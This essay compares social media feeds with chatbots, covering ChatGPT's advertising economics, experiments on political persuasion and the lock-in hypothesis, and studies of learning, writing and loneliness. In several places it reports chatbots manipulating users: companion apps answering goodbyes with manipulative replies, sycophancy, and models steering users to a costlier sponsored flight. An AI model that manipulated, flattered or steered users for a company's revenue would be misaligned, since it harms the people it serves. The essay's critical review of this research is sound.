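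OpenAI has since promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT as it introduces advertising. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) expects that promise to be hard to keep. Doubts about the company's incentives are reasonable, but they are not evidence that it has broken the promise.

Outsiders can check what a product does more easily than what its developers reward. Milli and colleagues used a browser extension and Twitter's API to compare Twitter's feed with a simple alternative. De Freitas and colleagues tested the companion apps by starting new conversations, which they automated on Chai and Flourish through the apps' APIs. Anyone could test ChatGPT's replies to goodbyes in the same way. Finding no manipulative replies would be reassuring about that one behaviour, but even none in 200 goodbyes, as on Flourish, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

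Such tests can't show what a company optimises for, because the same behaviour can come from a reward, an instruction or the original training text. Researchers could at least see how heavily Twitter weighted replies, because it published its code. An auditor checking OpenAI's promise would need a list of the rewards used in training, their weights, and the measures OpenAI used to decide which versions to release. OpenAI described some of these after the GPT-4o update, but gave no weights or test results.

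## Where feeds and chatbots differ in their influence on users

Companies can optimise feeds and chatbots for engagement in much the same way, but the two products reach people differently.

| | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the material | Software selects from existing posts | A model composes a reply for one user |
| Voices | Many, which often disagree | One |
| Who else can see it | Other users, who can dispute a post | Usually nobody |
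| What the user has to do | Look | Write something |
| How it adapts | Picks the next post from past behaviour | Can answer an objection during the argument |
| Cost of one more item | Almost nothing | Computing for every reply |

A feed can put politics in front of someone who opened the app to see a friend's holiday photos. A chatbot mostly writes about whatever the user raises, so it has fewer chances to change opinions on other subjects. But a chatbot can respond to the user's doubts, which may be why GPT-4o persuaded people more in conversation than with a single message in the British experiments.

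When a false claim spreads on social media, other users can reply to it, and journalists can find it. A chatbot's mistake about someone's medication may never reach anyone who would recognise it. The difference is only partial, since no two people see the same feed and some users post screenshots of their chats.

Ten accounts repeating a claim in a feed can make it look popular, which a single chatbot can't do. But a chatbot's user also doesn't see anyone disagree with the claim. When one model serves hundreds of millions of people, they all get the same errors, whereas the errors in a feed come from many writers and may partly cancel out.

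### What another message is worth to the company

A platform can show one more post for almost nothing, and each post is another chance to show an ad. A chatbot company pays for computing every time the model writes a reply. PMG (2026), an advertising agency and so an interested party, points out that heavier use raises costs under a subscription while revenue stays fixed, whereas advertising revenue can grow with use. A simple formula shows the difference:

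$$\text{monthly profit per user} = F + (a - c)\,n$$

F is the subscription fee, n is the number of replies, c is the computing cost of each reply, and a is the average ad revenue per reply. As a made-up example, suppose each reply costs half a cent. A subscriber who pays $8 and sees no ads leaves the company with $7 after 200 replies but only $3 after 1,000. A free user whose ads earn 0.7 cents per reply leaves it with 40 cents after 200 replies and $2 after 1,000. If the ads earned only 0.3 cents per reply, the company would lose more money the more that user chatted.

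Subscriptions still give a company some reason to make its chatbot engaging, because people who rarely use it will cancel. But once someone is sure to renew, further use only adds to the company's costs. If the chatbot shows ads that earn more than its replies cost, the company profits from further use even then.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American users of its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan, Fortune (2026) reported. By 21 October, it was offering ads in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Its chief financial officer said that after Cyber Monday, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*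 (2026). This rate projects recent sales over a full year, so a holiday peak inflates it. Even at that rate, ads would earn only about $2.50 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. Many users see no ads, so those who do must bring in more on average.

A separate system chooses ChatGPT's ads, but it uses the conversation to do so, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that it uses the topic of the current chat, not past chats or memories. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click. Payment per view rewards OpenAI for longer conversations, but payment per click rewards it for conversations about things to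 buy, so one question about running shoes may earn it more than an hour-long conversation about a break-up.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that even if this is true, a company that depends on advertising will gradually design its product to keep people using it. They expect chatbots to repeat Facebook's history, but offer no evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed since OpenAI introduced ads.

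Models will favour an advertiser if their operator asks them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the 12 models that the later paper tested, a short request from the user for a table stopped such recommendations, but few users would know to ask for one.

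OpenAI began allowing some health and finance ads in August and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* (Communicate) describes the first audit of ChatGPT's ads, in which researchers created 91 simulated accounts and found that those representing people with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. As of May 2026, Microsoft showed ads separately from its AI answers, Google showed them in AI search, and Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads.

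### What feeds do to political opinions

Researchers have studied feeds for much longer than chatbots, and have been able to switch the ranking on or off for real users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, working independently of X, randomly assigned 4,965 of its active American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

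Before the experiment, 1,206 participants had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives both effects in percentage points, relative to people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off (none significant) |
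|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This small effect came mostly from Republicans and independents. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

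If the process were reversible, switching the algorithm off should have moved the index about 0.12 the other way. The estimate was instead 0.02 in the conservative direction, and that half of the experiment included enough people to make the margin of error too narrow for a reversal of that size.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological one (27% compared with 22%) and far fewer from news organisations (11% compared with 27%). People who switched to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear even in a chronological feed. Long-term users of the ranked feed would already follow such accounts, so switching off the ranking would change less.

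Another possible reason is that the two groups already differed. The ranked feed was the default, so the people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may respond differently to political posts. The results held after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms mostly found no effect on attitudes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their attitudes didn't detectably change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two related experiments in which showing people fewer like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not make them less polarised. All of these experiments took something away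 from people who had already used the platforms for some time. If X's users are typical, such removals should have little effect.

The X results don't prove that Meta's algorithms had an earlier effect that the experiments missed. X has more political content than most platforms, and its ranking in 2023 favoured conservative posts. YouTube's ranking seems milder. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent audits that found very little ideological narrowing and no "rabbit holes" leading to extremist videos.

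### Whether chatbots push opinions together or apart

Nobody has run an equally good experiment on how everyday chatbot use affects political opinions. The most prominent direct comparison with social media is Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He had earlier used survey data to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. In March 2026, he used the same data to test chatbots and found that every one he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions.

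According to Hvylya, each chatbot in the test discussed 61 topics with simulated users, half of whom had a political persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. Even when the chatbots knew a user's politics, they steered committed partisans away from extreme beliefs on average, so sycophancy did not cancel the effect.

UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". One clear weakness is that a simulated user may give way to arguments that a real partisan would ignore. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets who posts on social media against where chatbot conversations lead. Neither half measures whether a real person's opinion changed. The analysis is better evidence about what chatbots write, which does seem more moderate than what the most active social media users write.

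Brady and Finkel accept that chatbots in experiments have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but researchers designed those chatbots to challenge people with evidence. A chatbot optimised for engagement might instead endorse its user's political grievances. The studies of personalisation make this plausible, since models mirrored users' politics more closely when past chats had revealed them.

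*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot that represented either their own political side or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Conversations that defied expectations, with an ally who disagreed or an opponent who agreed, reduced polarisation compared with conversations that confirmed them. A chatbot can therefore push people closer together or further apart depending on its instructions. The experiment doesn't show which of these an ordinary assistant does, since it doesn't normally claim to belong to a party.

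### The lock-in hypothesis

If chatbots do bring people's views closer together, they could also lead people to the same mistake. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen through a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from what people write. Eventually a whole population may settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

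In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making measurements, which are right on average but contain random errors. Everyone tells an AI what they currently believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although their own beliefs went into it. They therefore count their own measurements twice and become too confident, and the AI learns from that confidence in the next round. Early errors can then grow faster than new measurements correct them. This happens when:

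$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking a stated belief, and the confidence attached to it, at face value. Everyone eventually reaches the right answer if the group is below the threshold, but they all become certain of a wrong one if it is above. With 100 people, the group passes the threshold if both weights are just over 0.1.

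The condition is easy to meet because the model assumes that the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are. If the AI instead divides a total weight of 1 equally among them, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people discount each opinion more as a group grows. The AI in the model also gets all its information from users, whereas real AI systems learn from textbooks, web searches and problems with checkable answers.

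The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents ended up clustered near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same model played both the agents and the authority, and the researchers had instructed the agents to consult the authority and told them how far to trust it. The result may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano follows instructions more than how people form opinions. The agents also received no new outside evidence.

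The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when the website switched to an updated version of a model, which happened three times in the data.

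One would expect this if each update fed users' ideas back to them, but there were only three updates, and other things may have changed at about the same time. In a stricter analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the researchers' main measure was not (p = 0.07). The messages also show what people chose to write about, which isn't the same as what they believe. If an update made a model better at drafting essays on one popular topic, variety could fall without anyone changing their mind.

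The hypothesis is right that chatbots differ from feeds. A recommender learns each user's tastes separately, so the usual worry is that people end up in many small echo chambers. Developers mostly train a language model on the preferences of all its users together, which could produce a single very large echo chamber. By this reasoning, a society could become less polarised but worse at noticing its mistakes, because fewer people would hold the view that turned out to be right.

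### Attention and attachment

*Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for Humane Technology, argues that feeds turned people's attention into a product and that chatbots are now doing the same to their capacity to bond. The group has long campaigned against social media's business model. The newsletter relies on the work of Zak Stein, who has analysed dozens of cases and interviewed people whose lives got worse after they grew close to a chatbot. Such cases show that serious harm can accompany attachment, but not how common that harm is or whether the chatbot caused it.

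Some experiments on engagement support part of the claim. The companion apps' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes and Meta's training on heart reactions both suggest that a company can measurably increase engagement by making its chatbot seem more like a friend.

The word "economy" is harder to justify. Advertisers pay for attention by the thousand views. Nobody sells attachment that way, and ChatGPT's ads are priced by views and clicks, like ads in a feed. The nearest equivalent is a companion app that charges a subscription, since someone who has grown fond of a character may keep paying to avoid losing it. That is a plausible business, but most people don't use ChatGPT that way, since few of their messages concern relationships. People can also become attached to someone they know only from a feed, such as a favourite video maker.

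The critics also tend to assume that companies intend users to become attached to chatbots. Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, writes that nothing about the technology makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies choose to make them so. He is right that developers can reduce sycophancy, but it can also arise by accident, so its presence alone doesn't show that a company intended it. Whether using a chatbot makes people emotionally dependent is a separate question, which randomised trials can answer better than an analogy with social media can.

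### Products that combine the two

A feed can also show AI-generated material. OpenAI launched Sora, a TikTok-like app for AI-generated video, in September 2025. The following month, Dorn (2025) described a similar product from Meta in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

OpenAI closed Sora, its feed of AI-generated videos, because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had studied TikTok while working on Sora, and said he got "addicted" and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. An ordinary feed gets its videos from users for almost nothing, whereas OpenAI had to pay to generate them. Unlike a chatbot's reply, one generated video can be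 shown to many viewers, which spreads its cost, but a feed that made a new video for each viewer would lose that saving. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring Sora back.

Having a language model reorder existing videos is much cheaper. Ghasemian and colleagues tested this kind of reordering with the YouTube histories of 97 American adults, divided into 9,848 short viewing sessions. For each session, a model read summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched and of 30 that YouTube had recommended, then reordered the 30. The researchers tried three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

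When told only to match the person's interests, the models chose more relevant videos than YouTube had but a narrower range of political views. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos. The researchers then told the models to broaden the range of topics and views and to move conspiratorial and extreme videos down. These instructions substantially reduced the problem with all three models, and the lists were still more relevant than YouTube's.

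No viewer saw the new lists, so the test can't show what people would have watched or come to believe. The software that labeled videos as conspiratorial or extreme was also fairly unreliable. Human reviewers disagreed with its label on more than a third of the videos it flagged. Still, the two sets of lists differed only because of a short written instruction, which a company could change at any time without its users knowing.

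## Effects of heavy chatbot use on thinking, learning and writing

People who hand a mental task to a chatbot usually finish it faster or do it better. But work done with the chatbot's help, such as a good essay, is poor evidence of whether they can still do the task without it.

### Separating help from skill

To measure how chatbot use affects skill, researchers have to decide at random who practises with a chatbot, then give everyone the same test without one.

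Even then, a low score could mean that chatbot users lost skill or only that they learned less. Suppose two groups of students would both score 50 out of 100 before practising. One group then practises alone and the other with a chatbot. On a later test without the chatbot, the first group scores 62 and the second 55. The chatbot users learned less than they would have alone, but they didn't lose any skill. To detect a loss, researchers would need an equally hard test from before the practice, or a third group that didn't practise. Many trials have neither, so "AI harms learning" often means only that people gained less from practice.

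### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and published it in *PNAS* in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions covering around 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with only their textbook and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints without the answers.

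KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students who used a chatbot called GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. A student who would have scored 60 would get about 50. Students who used another chatbot, GPT Tutor, solved 127% more practice problems but only matched the test scores of students who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots helped a lot.

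The hints prevented the harm but didn't produce a detectable benefit. The two chatbots also differed in more than one way, so the trial can't show whether the teachers' guidance or the missing answers prevented the harm.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested people immediately after removing the chatbot. In two experiments, American adults worked through fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with every solution, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning before the last three problems, which were the same for everyone. A third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their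 answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: control group | Effect size (d) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, where weaker participants could get the answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they instead screened people with a short test beforehand. The effect on problems solved fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

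In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Those who asked for hints may already have been better at fractions or more motivated, so this gap doesn't show that hints are harmless and answers are not. People who had access to GPT-5 but reported not using it solved 89%, far more than the control group's 77%. GPT-5 can't have taught them anything, so they probably had a similar advantage from the start, even though the three easy screening problems didn't reveal it.

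Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder. But less practice would also make the last problems harder, and people may skip hard problems without having become less persistent in general. Some may have been annoyed to lose the tool. The researchers didn't test anyone hours or days later, so the effect could be short-lived.

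### A trial in which access to AI helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates learned more with a chatbot than without one. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI, and about 70% of the students allowed to use it did.

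Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have broken the rules on the later test.

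This trial may have come out differently partly because of how students spent their time. They could finish before the 35 minutes were up but couldn't leave the session early, and both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. The trial also involved a different kind of learning from the mathematics experiments. A student can learn facts about gene editing from a good explanation, but learning to add fractions takes practice, and a chatbot that supplies the answers removes that practice.

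How students used the chatbot also seems to matter. The researchers read the chat logs and found that 61% of those who used AI had it explain things or otherwise work with them, 9% had it do the work, and most of the rest did both. Those who had it do the work scored 1.50 standard deviations above the control group on their first essays, but 0.14 below it a week later, when they wrote without AI. However, 9% of the users would be only six or seven students, and they had chosen to work that way.

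### Homework since ChatGPT

Students doing homework can move on as soon as they have an answer. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but ALEKS's graph problems require them to read and move parts of a diagram on the screen. The researchers therefore compared how students' work on the two kinds of problem changed after ChatGPT's release.

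Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, and didn't detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also began to answer word problems relatively faster, but only when they were unsupervised.

The researchers then tested whether students could still solve word problems under supervision. The odds of a correct answer fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). At that rate, a student who would have been right 70% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

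Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both results, but the two could have separate causes. Students using chatbots during unsupervised tests would produce the rise, however they had studied. The fall could come from something that affected only word problems, such as weaker reading after the pandemic. The records don't show who used AI, and the supervised result rests on 6,698 answers rather than millions. Still, the drop in study time is large, its timing fits the AI explanation, and little other evidence covers years of ordinary use.

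### The wider evidence on education

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed this research in Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which try to test cause and effect, but only 32 met the standard. A language model did part of the screening and may have missed some good studies. Some of the 52 were very small, with as few as 20 participants.

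The reviewers conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. In Sierra Leone, teachers built a Google chatbot into half of the mathematics lessons that 1,423 pupils had over eight weeks, and the pupils' scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching. In the United States, an AI tutor on a mathematics platform slowed the practice of 6,997 pupils and, overall, did not improve what they remembered later.

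Withholding answers doesn't always help either. In one experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. This is roughly the opposite of the result in Turkey, although the hints there came from teachers rather than GPT-5.

Students who use chatbots may learn less partly because they spend less time studying. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Studying for a little over half as long would probably reduce learning even without a chatbot. A student who badly needed the time might still find the tradeoff worthwhile.

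Students are poor judges of how much they learn with AI. In a trial with 344 English pupils, those who took notes understood and remembered a text better than those who only used a chatbot, yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Contractor and Reyes asked students who hadn't been allowed AI how much it would have raised their scores on the second test. They guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the actual gain. Students can overestimate how much they learned from a lesson because it felt easy, just as readers can believe a sentence because it is easy to read.

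### Brain activity during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025) measured the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. Over three sessions, one group of 18 wrote with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no tools. The researchers used EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and calculated how closely the signals from different places were connected. Connectivity was strongest in people without tools and weakest in those with ChatGPT. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others.

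In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided and showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. The researchers took this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that persists after people stop using the tool.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise many objections to the EEG study of essay writing with ChatGPT. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools. The results and discussion sections also give contradictory accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

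The difference in quoting, 15 of 18 people (83%) compared with two of 18 (11%), is too large to be explained by the small sample. But people ordinarily remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted, which explains the difference without any decline in their memory. People who used a search engine quoted their essays as well as those without tools, so relying on a tool didn't in itself cause the problem.

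Only the fourth session bears on lasting effects, and it is the weakest part of the study. By then, the people without tools had practised writing alone three times and the ChatGPT group hadn't, so missed practice could explain the gap. The meaning of weaker connectivity is also unclear. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can reflect deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. The *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website calls the conclusions preliminary.

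### Critical thinking and skill at work

The evidence about working adults is largely self-reported. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of that use. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

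This survey can't show that AI makes people worse at thinking, though press coverage sometimes treats it as evidence of that. Lee and colleagues asked people how much effort they had made, but didn't test how well they could think and had no earlier measurements that would reveal a decline. Someone who barely checks a routine email may be making a sensible choice and still be able to find the flaws in a bad contract. People also misjudge their own work with AI. In a study that Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

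Studies that tested professionals without AI after they had used it have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. In another experiment, using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers', perhaps because the seniors knew enough to learn from its drafts.

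All of these people were learning something, whereas a study of colonoscopies comes closer to showing that people can lose a skill they already have. Before several clinics introduced AI that helps to spot growths, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. But as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other things may have changed over the same period. The software also analyses images and isn't a chatbot, so the result shows at most that deskilling is possible.

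### Writing assistants and the writer's own views

A writing assistant can affect what people think as well as how well they write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations in grey text from a language model set up to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. The suggestions shifted what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

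This differs from the persuasion experiments with chatbots because nobody openly tried to convince the writers. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on watching people write with such an assistant. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, so they felt in control, but the assistant had already selected which ideas they would consider. If someone with mixed feelings about social media sees five true points against it and none in its favour, they can agree with all five and end up with a lopsided essay. The researchers say that their study isn't strictly causal and that their conclusions apply mainly to assistants with a definite slant.

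Some of the persuasion may come from the act of writing, since people like to be consistent and have just put their name to an argument. If so, the change in their views might fade once they think about the subject again. A survey taken right after the writing can't show whether the change lasts. That would take a second survey weeks later.

People also let AI state their views for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals, as a rating, a few bullet points or a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned each response into a paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their view. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. The rate stayed below 30% for every model and every kind of input, including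 ratings alone, which gave the model none of the person's reasons.

Some of the paragraphs may have needed no editing, and people in a study have little reason to edit carefully. But a reader who assumed that such a paragraph was the writer's own reasoning would often be wrong, because the model had supplied the arguments. If many people publish text like this, public opinion could look more uniform than it is. Later models might also be trained on it, which would add to the loop of repeated retraining that Qiu and colleagues describe.

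### Whether writing and ideas become more alike

If millions of people take suggestions from a few models, their work would probably become more similar, and several experiments support this. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI ideas made individual stories more creative but made the stories as a group less varied. Contractor and Reyes also cite work showing that AI-assisted brainstorming produced less varied ideas and that customer-support staff who used AI used more similar language.

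Their own experiment found no such effect. They had software represent the meaning of each essay as a long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Here a and b are the lists for two essays, and lists that point in exactly the same direction score 1. Similarity averaged 0.16 for essays on different topics, 0.72 for essays on the same topic that answered different questions, and 0.79 for essays that answered the same question. Access to AI raised similarity within a group by 0.003, which was not significant, and the difference was still near zero a week later, when everyone wrote without AI.

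Contractor and Reyes suggest that essay questions allow many valid answers, whereas the other tasks draw people towards the same solutions. But brainstorming is at least as open-ended as an essay, though their explanation may hold for customer support. A simpler explanation is that most of their students asked ChatGPT to explain things and wrote the essay themselves. Every student also received the same introductory reading, and the essays resembled it closely (0.81), so there may have been little variety for AI to remove. The similarity measure also mainly captures content and could miss a shared style.

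The same caution applies to Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment, in which essays written with ChatGPT resembled one another in their phrases, names and topics, but essays within each of the other two groups were also alike.

Speech may offer a better test of whether convergence lasts, because people usually talk without a chatbot's help. Contractor and Reyes cite Yakura and colleagues (2024), who found that spoken language has shifted towards words that language models use especially often. If people use these words in unscripted conversation, the habit has outlasted the session with the chatbot. However, some speakers read from scripts that a chatbot helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. People can also share more vocabulary without sharing more ideas. To test whether ideas stay alike, researchers would have to take the chatbot away from people who had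 used it for months, then compare their ideas with those of people who never had it.

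## Effects on loneliness, mood and dependence

To measure loneliness, researchers have to ask people how they feel, and the answers depend on many things besides chatbot use. Lonely people may also seek out chatbots, so random assignment matters even more here than in research on learning, where researchers can test what students have learned.

### A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: personal (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (such as learning to budget) or anything the person liked. This made nine groups of about 109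 people. The 981 who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence (needing a chatbot for comfort or company). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first analysis. After adjustment for how long people had used the chatbot, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, instead reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

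The adjustment may partly explain the change. Participants chose how long to chat after the researchers had assigned them to a group, and the assignment may have influenced that choice. If an engaging voice keeps contented people talking but only lonely people chat for long by text, then voice users who chatted for a long time would be less lonely to begin with than text users who chatted just as long. The later result is safer to rely on, but it doesn't rule out small effects, because comparing two groups of about 330 people is likely to detect only differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more.

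In both versions, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less, and the heaviest users also became more dependent on it. Because people chose how much to use it, these findings don't show that the chatbot harmed anyone.

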